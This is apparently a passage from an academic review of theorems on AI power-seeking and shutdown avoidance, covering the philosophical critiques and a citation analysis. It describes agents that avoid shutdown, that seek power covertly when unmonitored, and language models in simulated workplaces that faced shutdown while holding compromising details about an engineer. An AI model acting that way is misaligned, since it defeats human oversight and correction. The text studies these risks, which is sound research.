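Defenders of the theorems can accept this result, but then telling agents about Dreamland would stop them from avoiding shutdown. Alternatively, they can object that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. Thorstad sympathises with this objection, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting states without asking what agents care about, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown used that method.

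The best reply is to accept the second answer and correct the count, though no one in this literature has worked this out in print. An agent that wants paperclips gains nothing from 98 states without them, while staying in the ordinary world gives it access to many states with different numbers of paperclips. One could therefore shuffle the weights of features such as the number of paperclips, as the 2022 definition permits. Agents may well still tend to avoid shutdown under this count, since many features depend on what an active agent does, but Dreamland would lose most of its appeal. Making this correction means conceding Thorstad's point, however, because the result then depends on an assumption about what sort of things agents value.

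*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a simple fix, watching for power-seeking and penalising it, may not work. Power-seeking often leads to useful results that earn reward, so the same training could teach an agent to seek power discreetly, or only when nobody is monitoring it closely. This objection doesn't apply to Dreamland, which involves no punishment.

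The last challenge in the 2024 paper is amorality. Given a choice between shutting down and permanently disempowering humanity, an agent whose reward function is the true moral one shuts down. Most shuffles of that reward function would have favoured some form of disempowerment, but Thorstad denies that this makes an agent with even modest moral motivation dangerous. Similarly, if a person meets an old lady and can help, mug, insult or murder her, most shuffles of the moral values favour one of the three crimes, but nobody concludes that the person will probably commit one.

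The standard published reply is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, roughly that intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals. An agent might understand that an act is wrong and not care. Tarsney lists this thesis, without defending it, among the premises of the argument for catastrophic risk. Thorstad would say the thesis shows only that amoral agents are possible, whereas the argument requires them to be likely.

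Mugging the old lady also differs from avoiding shutdown in a way that favours the theorems, because it helps with hardly any of a person's other aims, while staying on helps with almost all of an agent's, including kind ones. A robot nurse that cares about its patients has a reason to keep running. The counting argument can't account for this difference, since it treats three crimes and three futures alike, so Thorstad's example is a fair objection to it. The example is less effective against the informal thesis that the count was meant to capture.

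### What changed in Thorstad's 2026 paper

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reduces the five challenges to three. Premise shifting and threat durability remain, nearly unchanged. The wise fool problem has gone as a separate heading. His concerns about designers and morality reappear in a new challenge, which he calls the motivational inertness of involution. (An involution is a relabelling that swaps states in pairs, as in the 2021 proofs.)

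The new challenge starts from an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Swapping the value of shutdown with that of a state in one of the rooms makes the agent head for that room instead. These alternative values play no part in the agent's psychology. Thorstad thinks the worry must therefore be that the agent is *lucky* to accept shutdown, because slightly different training could easily have given it one of the alternatives.

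He replies that such values need not be ones the agent could easily have had. He values helping the old lady at 1 and robbing her at −100. With different genes and parents he would have been a different person, but he doesn't find it plausible that he could easily have valued robbery at 1 and help at −100. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 increases the number of ways to shuffle his values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to become a criminal. He expects the same to hold for a superintelligent agent with reasonable but imperfect training.

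This is a better objection than designer neutrality because it identifies what the theorems leave out, a measure of how close the shuffled values are to the actual ones. The strongest reply is in Krakovna and Kramár's 2023 paper, which predates the objection. Two goals that recommend the same actions throughout training are close in the relevant sense, because the agent's behaviour gives training no basis for favouring either. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal from such a pair.

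Thorstad responds to cases like CoinRun in a new section on what he calls the argument from misalignment, which holds that people will soon deploy misaligned agents and that these will pursue power to a catastrophic degree. He doesn't dispute that agents sometimes learn goals slightly different from the intended ones. An agent that values people drinking green tea a little too much is misaligned by the usual definitions, but harmless. A catastrophe requires an agent that gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or one that values something else so highly that it outweighs the harm. According to Thorstad, the known examples of misgeneralisation fall well short of this and often involve very simple systems. He adds that broader training makes such errors rarer.

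For example, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research. It declined and gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that the model understands what people want, but a conversational answer is weak evidence of how a system would behave when it has a goal and the means to pursue it.

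The 2026 paper also leaves out the critique of Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares's 2015 theorems that took up much of the earlier version. In its place, under the heading "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad draws a more general lesson from Gallow, that anyone who wants to predict dangerous power-seeking must make substantive assumptions about how agents learn and what environments they train in. He concludes that the best-known arguments don't yet justify the attention that governments and philanthropists give to this risk, but he doesn't claim to have shown that AI agents are safe.

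### Power as a range of lotteries

Tarsney, also a philosopher, takes a position between the theorems and their critics. He thinks Gallow and Thorstad have shown that nobody had yet given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal, and he tries to give one using weaker assumptions about what agents want and what situations they face.

His framework replaces the MDP with a finite decision tree. The agent chooses the branch at some points, chance determines it at others, and every path ends in one of at least three outcomes. A strategy for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and this set of probabilities is called a "lottery". The agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries it can bring about. The agent maximises expected utility, but it can assign any utilities to the outcomes. The framework has no discount rate or rewards at each time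 step, so the proofs no longer depend on a particular way of adding up reward.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by generating its utilities at random under three conditions. First, swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change the probability of the assignment, which is the same symmetry that orbits express. Second, every region of possible utilities has a positive probability. Third, the agent is practically certain to value some outcomes more than others.

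He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent with random utilities that chooses between more and less of something, such as power. Convergence is *weak* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose more as to choose less, *strict* if it is always more likely to choose more, and *absolute* if it chooses more with probability 1. Each must hold for every random distribution that meets the three conditions. The "most" of the 2021 paper resembles the weak version, because both allow an even split.

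Tarsney defines four kinds of power and proves how strong the convergence is for each:

| Kind of power | One position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | it offers all of the other's lotteries and some extra ones | strict |
| Interiority | it extends the other's lotteries in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | it offers a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and some extra ones | weak |
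| Permuted interiority | it extends a relabelled copy of them in every direction | strict |

A small example shows why interiority is so strong. In one position, three outcomes are equally likely and the agent can't change that. In another, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The second position is better for the agent unless it is indifferent among all three outcomes.

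Permuted inclusion is the closest to the copies in the 2021 paper, and it is the weakest. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose either 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, which is a relabelled copy of those probabilities, or 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down offers more choice, but the two moves are equally likely, because an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2. The extra option doesn't change this, since only agents that would already go down prefer it.

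Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition and therefore uninteresting. Tarsney grants that his proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but thinks they still have content. They imply that an agent may give something up or take some risk to gain power, and with interiority it certainly will if the risk is small enough. They also cover more specific goals, such as survival. An agent that no longer exists has one lottery left, which it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing, so survival gives it more power by inclusion. Free information similarly increases an agent's power, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. The argument for resources is looser, because it requires that money or computing power help with every possible end.

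### Why near-absolute power is different

The weakness of these results is that they leave many choices unranked. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is likelier to choose. His proof compares two positions, which are easy to work out for ten outcomes:

- In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
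- In the second, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others.

An agent that is easy to please values nine outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It can expect a utility of 1 in the first position and 11/12 in the second, so it prefers the first, where it can rule out its one bad outcome. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and nine at 0. It can expect only 1/9 in the first position and 1/4 in the second, so it prefers the second, where it can make its one good outcome more likely. Which position a random agent tends to choose depends on which type is more common, and symmetry doesn't determine that. The ranking of the two positions by POWER in the 2021 sense would also change with the distribution.

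Most real choices involve this kind of trade-off. Seeking high office, for example, rules out a quiet private life. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict little about agents in a world like today's, where even the most powerful individuals can't control everything and trying to do so is dangerous.

Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, removes the trade-off because it includes every other kind of influence. Both agents in the example would get a utility of 1 from it. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. So if future agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the gaps in the ranking matter much less.

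The same example shows that whether an agent seeks power still depends on what it could lose. Suppose a failed bid for absolute power leaves an agent with a utility of 0. The agent that is hard to please can otherwise expect 1/4 at best, so it makes the attempt whenever its chance of success exceeds 1/4. The agent that is easy to please can already get a utility of 1 by ruling out one outcome, so it doesn't make the attempt. Tarsney states a similar exception in general terms, saying that an agent won't seek power if its prospects are already very good or if it would have to give up or risk a great deal.

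This result doesn't show that real agents have anything like random goals, and he allows that their values could predictably make them averse to seeking power. He also leaves open how likely a random agent is to try to gain power when the attempt may well fail, although he remarks that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

### Does a count of goals predict what training produces?

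Nobody in this dispute has found an error that overturns the 2021 or 2022 theorems. The main disagreement is about the weight that each goal should get. A simple extension of the counting argument shows how much depends on it. Suppose every goal that accepts shutdown has n shuffled partners that avoid it, and that training makes the accepting goal at most w times as likely as each partner. Ignoring ties, the probability that the agent avoids shutdown is then at least

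n/(n + w).

With n = 1,000, this guarantees 99.9 per cent if w is 1, 50 per cent if w is 1,000, and about 0.1 per cent if w is a million. Krakovna and Kramár set w to 1 by assuming a uniform draw. Thorstad in effect holds that w is enormous for an agent with decent moral learning, because its shuffled values were never a serious possibility. Turner's earlier argument about program length allowed w to be as large as 2^k with a single partner. The theorems give n, but none of these papers measures w.

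The weight could also be less than 1, because training might favour power-seeking more than a count would suggest. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that staying active and gaining resources often produce results that trainers reward. The maze network shows that training is very far from a uniform draw, but it doesn't show whether the weight is above or below 1, because the mouse never faced a choice about shutdown.

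Some readers treat the extension to learned goals as more settled than this. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on human override, describes power-seeking as "proven or measured" in the settings where proof and measurement are currently possible, including learned goals. It mentions the "training-compatibility assumptions" and leaves open whether today's most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost. But a reader could easily miss that those assumptions include the uniform draw, which is what turns a count of compatible goals into a probability.

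Tarsney and Thorstad also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Tarsney uses random utilities to represent knowing nothing about an agent's goals, and argues that if a tendency appears under that assumption, designers must show they have removed it. Thorstad replies that nobody is that ignorant, since designers choose the training data, watch the results and build systems that can understand moral reasons. In Thorstad's view, there is no special reason to treat a prediction that ignores all of this as the default.

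The two sides are closer to agreeing on what would help. Krakovna suggested that staying switched on would serve many of the motives a network might pick up from its rewards. Thorstad asks for assumptions about how agents learn and what they train on. Both point towards a theory of which goals training produces, and counting shuffled rewards can't replace that theory.

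## Who cites the theorems, and for what

Most papers that cite the theorems are about AI safety. In a sample of 18, eight are safety research, five are about evaluating language models for risky behaviour, three are philosophy about AI risk, and two have a different main aim. Only one paper in the sample, on agents that learn to help others, uses a theorem to justify a learning method.

### Citation counts and the sample

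Aggregator websites listed 61 citations for the 2021 paper in July 2025 and 21 for the 2022 paper in June 2026. These counts are unconfirmed, and because they date from almost a year apart, they are a poor basis for comparing the two papers. Dated counts from the usual citation indexes, Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, were not available for either paper.

The sample comes from text searches of research papers, nearly all on arXiv, not from a citation index. A work counts if it cites the 2021 paper in its text or reference list. At least nine of the 18 works also cite the 2022 paper. The 2024 and 2026 versions of Thorstad's critique count as one work.

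Ten of the 18 date from April to October 2026, so the sample is weak evidence about the first years after publication. Only seven had appeared by July 2025, about one in nine of the 61 implied by the aggregator figure. Searches for words like "power-seeking" and "shutdown" also find safety papers more easily than, for example, a robotics paper that mentions the theorems once. The sample is therefore better evidence of which kinds of use exist than of how common each is.

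The table sorts each work by its stated aim and, in doubtful cases, by its authors' affiliations and acknowledgements. "Background" means that a work cites the theorems to support a general statement. The "field only" column counts works that list the theorems in their references, but does not assign those works a use.

| Field | Extension | Support for a method | Criticism | Background | Field only | Total |
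|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| Language-model evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Philosophy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mainstream reinforcement learning | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

Two of the three safety works that extend the theorems are by Turner, the 2022 paper and his thesis. The third is Krakovna and Kramár's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. In philosophy, Tarsney extends the theorems, Thorstad criticises them, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists both papers as references. The policy row is empty, but this is weak evidence that policy documents don't cite the theorems, because text searches of a research archive would seldom find such documents.

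Sorting the citing papers by venue rather than aim would have given a different picture. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, by Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann, appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference of similar standing to NeurIPS. It uses the vocabulary of mainstream reinforcement learning, such as policies, rewards and generalisation. But it counts here as safety research because it argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match people across a wide range of tasks, may learn goals that conflict with human interests. An essay on an online forum reports, second-hand, that reviewers liked an earlier version but the chair rejected it as "too speculative".

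### How safety papers use the theorems

Ngo and his co-authors argue that many goals give an agent a reason to seek power, that training would reinforce such goals, and that misaligned systems could gain control of important levers of power. They cite the 2021 theorems to support the first claim, along with Bostrom's informal thesis and Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch coffee if you're dead.

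The rest of the argument depends little on the theorems, and readers can judge it without knowing what orbits are. The case for the second claim is that a system that had its own long-term goals and understood its situation would see two advantages in earning high reward during training. People would be more likely to trust and deploy it, and training would be less likely to change its goals.

The paper also predicts that, all else equal, a system will learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many tasks require resources, for example, so training could repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. This differs from instrumental convergence because the system would then want resources for their own sake. The heuristic is rough, but it addresses how training weights different goals, which the counting arguments leave open.

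Ngo had told Turner years earlier that it was misguided to think about optimal policies at all. Consistent with that view, Ngo's paper cites the theorem only as a formal statement of an idea and relies on other arguments for expecting trained systems to seek power.

*Existential Indifference* (2026), which argues that a safe superintelligence must have no preference for its own survival, also cites the 2021 paper as background. It then discusses experiments by Lynch and colleagues (2025), who put sixteen language models in simulated workplaces. Each model was about to be shut down and could read damaging private details about the engineer who was going to do it. *Existential Indifference* attributes the models' self-preservation mainly to training text full of human survival instinct, not to reasoning from first principles. If that is right, the behaviour isn't evidence for the mechanism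 in the theorems, which does not depend on human instinct. It would be closer to the sceptics' old point, except that language models could pick up the instinct from what people write.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) uses the theorems to motivate a proposal about where an AI system might operate. It argues that if Earth is the system's main arena, power-seeking will seem to point towards consolidating control there. It takes from the 2021 paper the premise that capable agents may seek power, but that paper's mathematics does not distinguish between planets. *The Veto Variable* also cites both papers as background, in its case to an argument about human override.

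At least some safety researchers read the philosophers' replies as well. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) lists both theorem papers, both versions of Thorstad's critique, and Tarsney's paper.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), which is not in the sample, makes nearly the same claim without using the theorems. It argues that staying alive is useful for a wide range of reward functions, citing Omohundro and Bostrom. It then describes a different route to shutdown evasion. If an agent is meant to shut down but comes to treat steps towards shutdown as rewarding in themselves, it may stay on indefinitely to keep collecting reward for those steps. This problem comes from confusing means with ends, and it could arise even with a goal that most people would expect to make an agent easy to switch off.

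### Evaluations of language models

The five evaluation works are about how current language models behave or how to test them. *ShutdownMod* (2026) provides a way to turn any trajectory (a record of what an agent did) into a shutdown test. *PowerBench* (2026) measures bias in how models respond to requests that would shift power. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) measures the tendency of language-model agents to pursue instrumental behaviours, and *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does the same for self-preservation. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) is a position paper about evaluation methods.

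None of these is a test of the theorems. The theorems are proved, so no experiment could refute them in an environment that meets their conditions, but one could test whether *trained* agents follow the same pattern. Someone would have to train agents on one reward function and on many shuffled versions of it, then count how many keep their options open. In the five-state world, going right maximises average reward in 80 of the 120 arrangements, so the experiment would show whether trained agents also go right in about 80.

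An evaluation of a finished language model has no such set of counterparts. The model has one training history, and its developers tried to choose a good one. If the model resists shutdown, that is worth knowing whatever the theorems predict. A model that complies may be one of the minority of cases the theorems allow. *The Veto Variable* mentions power-seeking measured in gridworlds, small test environments made of squares, which sounds closer to a real test of the theorems.

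Observed resistance to shutdown also has competing explanations. *Instrumental Choices* cites a 2025 post by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda on whether shutdown resistance reflects self-preservation or ambiguous instructions. *ShutdownMod* cites work by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues whose title attributes resistance in some leading models to incomplete tasks. The incomplete-task explanation fits the informal idea of instrumental convergence quite well, since a model can't finish a task if it is switched off, but the ambiguous-instructions explanation doesn't, since a model might keep working only because it misread what its user wanted.

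*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* describes theories of instrumental convergence as mainly about reinforcement-learning agents, then turns to recent work that probes language models directly. Developers also train language models with reinforcement learning, so the two categories overlap. The difference between optimal policies and trained ones is more important, and it exists for every kind of learned agent.

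### A helper that keeps doors open

*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021), one of the earliest works in the sample, makes the clearest use of a theorem in mainstream reinforcement learning. It uses instrumental convergence, usually a source of worry, as a way to help people. A robot may not know what a person wants, but if open options are useful for most goals, the robot can probably help by keeping the person's options open.

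They train an "altruistic" agent to increase the choices of another agent, the leader, and they measure choice in three ways:

- *Discrete choice* is the number of states the leader can reach within n steps.
- *Entropic choice* is the entropy of the leader's state after n steps. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread.
- *Immediate choice* is the entropy of the leader's next action.

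The altruistic agent, which never observes the leader's reward, chooses actions to maximise the discounted sum of the leader's choice, Σ γ^t C(s_t), where C is any of these measures.

In one test, a door separates the leader from an apple, its only source of reward. The door stays open only while the altruistic agent stands on a switch, so standing there serves the agent's objective of letting the leader reach more places. Across three environments, the altruistic agents did about as well as agents trained explicitly to cooperate, and in some cases better. Franzmeyer and his co-authors also report cases where maximising the leader's choice left the leader worse off.

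Franzmeyer and colleagues cite proposition 6.9 of the 2021 paper, the result on keeping options open, for theoretical support. The result suits their work on helping another agent better than it suits predictions about AI systems, because a helper may not know what the other agent wants, while predictions about a system must account for what its designers chose. It is still an imperfect fit, since people's goals aren't random shuffles of one another.

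The measures of choice also differ from the one in Proposition 6.9, which compares whole sets of visit distributions. In the 2021 paper's running example, an agent in an idling state on either side can reach two states, so the two sides score equally on discrete choice, although POWER is higher on the right.

Another difference is that entropic and immediate choice depend on what the leader *tends to do*, not on everything it could do. Suppose the leader can move in four directions. If it picks one at random, its immediate choice is 2 bits. If it takes one direction 97 per cent of the time and each of the others 1 per cent, the figure falls to about 0.24 bits, although all four directions are still open. An altruistic agent could therefore raise its score by steering the leader to places where it is undecided. So the theorem gives a reason to value open options, but the evidence that these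 particular measures work comes from the experiments.

This is the best mainstream example, but it is close enough to safety research to be a borderline case for the sorting rule. The authors worked at Oxford and DeepMind, and their stated aim is an agent that learns to assist without being told the goal. But they also describe altruistic behaviour as a possible step towards value alignment, and they cite Russell and Bostrom.

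The other work in this group, *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025), studies Self-AIXI, a mathematical model of a universal learning agent that also predicts its own behaviour. It reinterprets one term in that model as a built-in bonus for empowerment, the older measure of how strongly an agent can influence its future. The paper mentions Turner and colleagues as examples of writers who treat power-seeking as purely instrumental, but doesn't use their theorem. It argues that power-seeking can also come from the bonus itself. Its conclusion discusses conflicts with human interests, so it too is only partly outside safety.

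### Other searches of mainstream reinforcement learning

Searches on empowerment, state-visitation distributions and skill discovery, reward design, and power in cooperative learning found no further confirmed citations, though some may exist. Several of the papers they returned are close to the theorems in subject and show how researchers in the field use similar mathematics.

In unsupervised skill discovery, an agent practises without reward so that it can learn later tasks faster. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analyse this problem geometrically in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*. Like Turner and colleagues, they describe each policy by a list of the discounted time it spends in each state. The possible lists form a solid with flat faces, and for any reward function at least one optimal policy lies at a corner.

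In the 2021 paper's terms, the corners are the non-dominated lists. Each is the unique best for some reward function. In the five-state world with average reward, the shape is a triangle with corners "always in A", "always in B" and "always in C". A policy that flips a coin between A and B lies halfway along an edge and is never the unique best.

Eysenbach and his co-authors prove that a popular family of skill-discovery methods doesn't find an optimal skill for every reward function. They also prove that the average of the skills it finds is the best starting point for a certain way of adapting to a worst-case reward. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) addresses the related problem of finding the smallest set of policies that covers every corner. It suggests that its algorithm can solve this problem, but only with as many features as there are states.

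These papers are about how to find the corners, or how well an agent can do without finding them all. The 2021 theorems are about which of two groups of corners more often contains the best one. A researcher who wants a set of useful skills has little need to know that.

The search also found *Constrained Ensemble Exploration for Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2024), which divides the states into clusters and rewards each skill for visiting its own cluster evenly. It proves that skills that do this perfectly also cover the whole state space as evenly as possible. The method aims for wide coverage from the start, so it doesn't depend on a claim about what most reward functions favour.

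The theorems count reward functions to show why open options are useful, and work on empowerment reaches a similar conclusion without needing a reward function. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) connects several versions of empowerment to how sensitive a physical system is to small pushes. Where a system is highly sensitive, small actions lead to many different futures, which the paper uses to explain why empowerment produces lifelike behaviour.

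The search on cooperation found a paper with links to AI safety. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a form of power that an algorithm can measure and penalise. It proves that stable outcomes always exist when agents limit this kind of power, and it presents two algorithms that guide agents towards using less of it, including in two versions of the cooking game Overcooked. The authors thank members of the Center for Human-Compatible AI and received funding from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. The search on reward design and on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour, found only the 2021 paper and Turner's thesis.

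### Do citing works describe the results accurately?

Ten of the works contain a passage that describes the theorems or their scope. Seven of these passages state a result, and all seven keep the restriction to optimal policies. They differ in how they treat the other conditions:

| Work | Condition on the environment | Reward functions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Turner and Tadepalli | full observability only | most |
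| Franzmeyer and colleagues | symmetry, and separate regions | most, but one sentence omits this |
| *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* | a wide class, not described | random ones |
| Thorstad | full formal statement | most |
| *Existential Indifference* | "broad conditions" | not stated |
| *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* | "certain structural conditions" | a statistical tendency |
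| *The Veto Variable* | certain symmetries | most |

The lead author made one of the loosest statements of the earlier result in the abstract of the 2022 paper, which describes it as holding "in fully observable environments" and does not mention symmetry. That summary does not hold for the one-way street example from the 2021 debate, which is fully observable.

Franzmeyer and his co-authors give the symmetry condition and the requirement that the two actions lead to separate regions, but they state the result backwards. In their notation, action a leads to the smaller set of futures and a′ to the larger one, yet they report a proof that a is more likely to be optimal. In the next sentence they get the direction right but overstate the result, claiming that an optimal agent *will* choose the action that leads to more states. A few lines later they correct this, noting that no single optimal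 policy is guaranteed to behave this way. The reversal doesn't affect their method, which uses the result in the correct direction.

Thorstad gives the fullest account of any critic in the sample, with both main propositions and their conditions. Two of his informal explanations are less accurate, including his claim that states with more options tend to be optimal *because* they have more power. Turner proves in his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that this inference fails, since an action can tend to seek more POWER without tending to be optimal. The two results share a symmetry condition, but neither is the reason for the other.

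He also writes that agents tend to avoid 1-cycles, which he defines as states that lead only to themselves. But in the five-state world, A, B and C are all 1-cycles, and every agent ends up in one of them, though for any particular one, most reward functions make the agent avoid it. Neither point weakens his main objections. His list of follow-up theorems also includes a 2020 work by Turner and Schneider, probably by mistake, since its title in his references is "Could you merge with AI?"

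*Existential Indifference* goes furthest beyond what the theorems prove. It lists four goals that Bostrom and Omohundro expected capable systems to share: survival, keeping their goals unchanged, improving their own thinking, and acquiring resources. It then states that Turner and colleagues "formalize this". The theorems cover keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, while resources appear only in a conjecture. *Existential Indifference* also says the theorems show that agents seek the power to *prevent* shutdown, although the model contains no person who could try to shut the agent down. It comes close to citing the Turner paper as a formal proof of a core argument for AI risk, which a reader had warned against in 2021.

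*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* states the 2021 result reasonably well but says the results "extend" to agents with learned goals, without mentioning Krakovna and Kramár's assumption that training picks uniformly among the goals that fit. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* does better by saying that power-seeking *can* remain likely in trained agents under simplifying assumptions.

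*The Veto Variable* quotes the 2021 conditions but simplifies the 2022 result. It describes a decision-maker as retargetable if its objective can be set to different goals within a family. Retargetability also requires the agent's choices to change with the goal, and DQN's choices don't in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The other three passages describe the work without stating a theorem. Tarsney notes that the earlier theorems make substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces. He describes their agents as maximising a discounted sum of rewards. This fits the result on keeping options open, but the shutdown result uses average reward. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* describes the theories as limited to reinforcement-learning agents. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* associates Turner and colleagues with the idea that agents manipulate their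 reward channel, which no theorem in either paper addresses.

Of these passages, only the one in *The Veto Variable* was written after Turner's May 2023 warning and includes a caution about reasoning from optimal policies to trained ones. The warning is on his forum post, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, so a researcher who finds the paper through its conference page would have no reason to see it. In it, Turner also recommends the 2022 paper as the more realistic treatment of reward functions, but several works in the sample appear to rely on the 2021 paper alone.

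### Possible reasons for the pattern

Thorstad thinks theorists turned to formal proofs about power-seeking partly because informal arguments about misaligned AI had failed to persuade opponents. The same motive may explain some of the citations. *The Veto Variable* presents the formal results as moving the question "beyond intuition", and citing a theorem could help a safety author whose paper might otherwise strike a conference chair as speculative.

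Any explanation for why so few mainstream papers cite the theorems is conjecture. One possible reason is that the theorems compare how many reward functions favour each of two options, but don't give engineers an algorithm to run or a guarantee of faster learning. Computing POWER also takes a lot of computation, because it generally requires the optimal value of a state under many reward functions. In a large environment, finding the optimum for even one reward function is already a hard learning problem. Franzmeyer and his co-authors took the general idea from the theorem and replaced POWER with measures they could estimate by watching another agent move.

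Researchers had also been using empowerment since 2005, before the theorems were available, and could maximise it without making any claim about most goals. The symmetry conditions may have put others off, since they are difficult to check in an irregular environment and checking them supports only a statement about shuffled goals.

Language models may also have drawn attention away from the question the theorems were meant to answer. Researchers can now put an agent in a shutdown scenario and record what it does. That record is more useful to someone deciding whether to deploy the agent than a count of the reward functions under which an optimal agent would resist shutdown.
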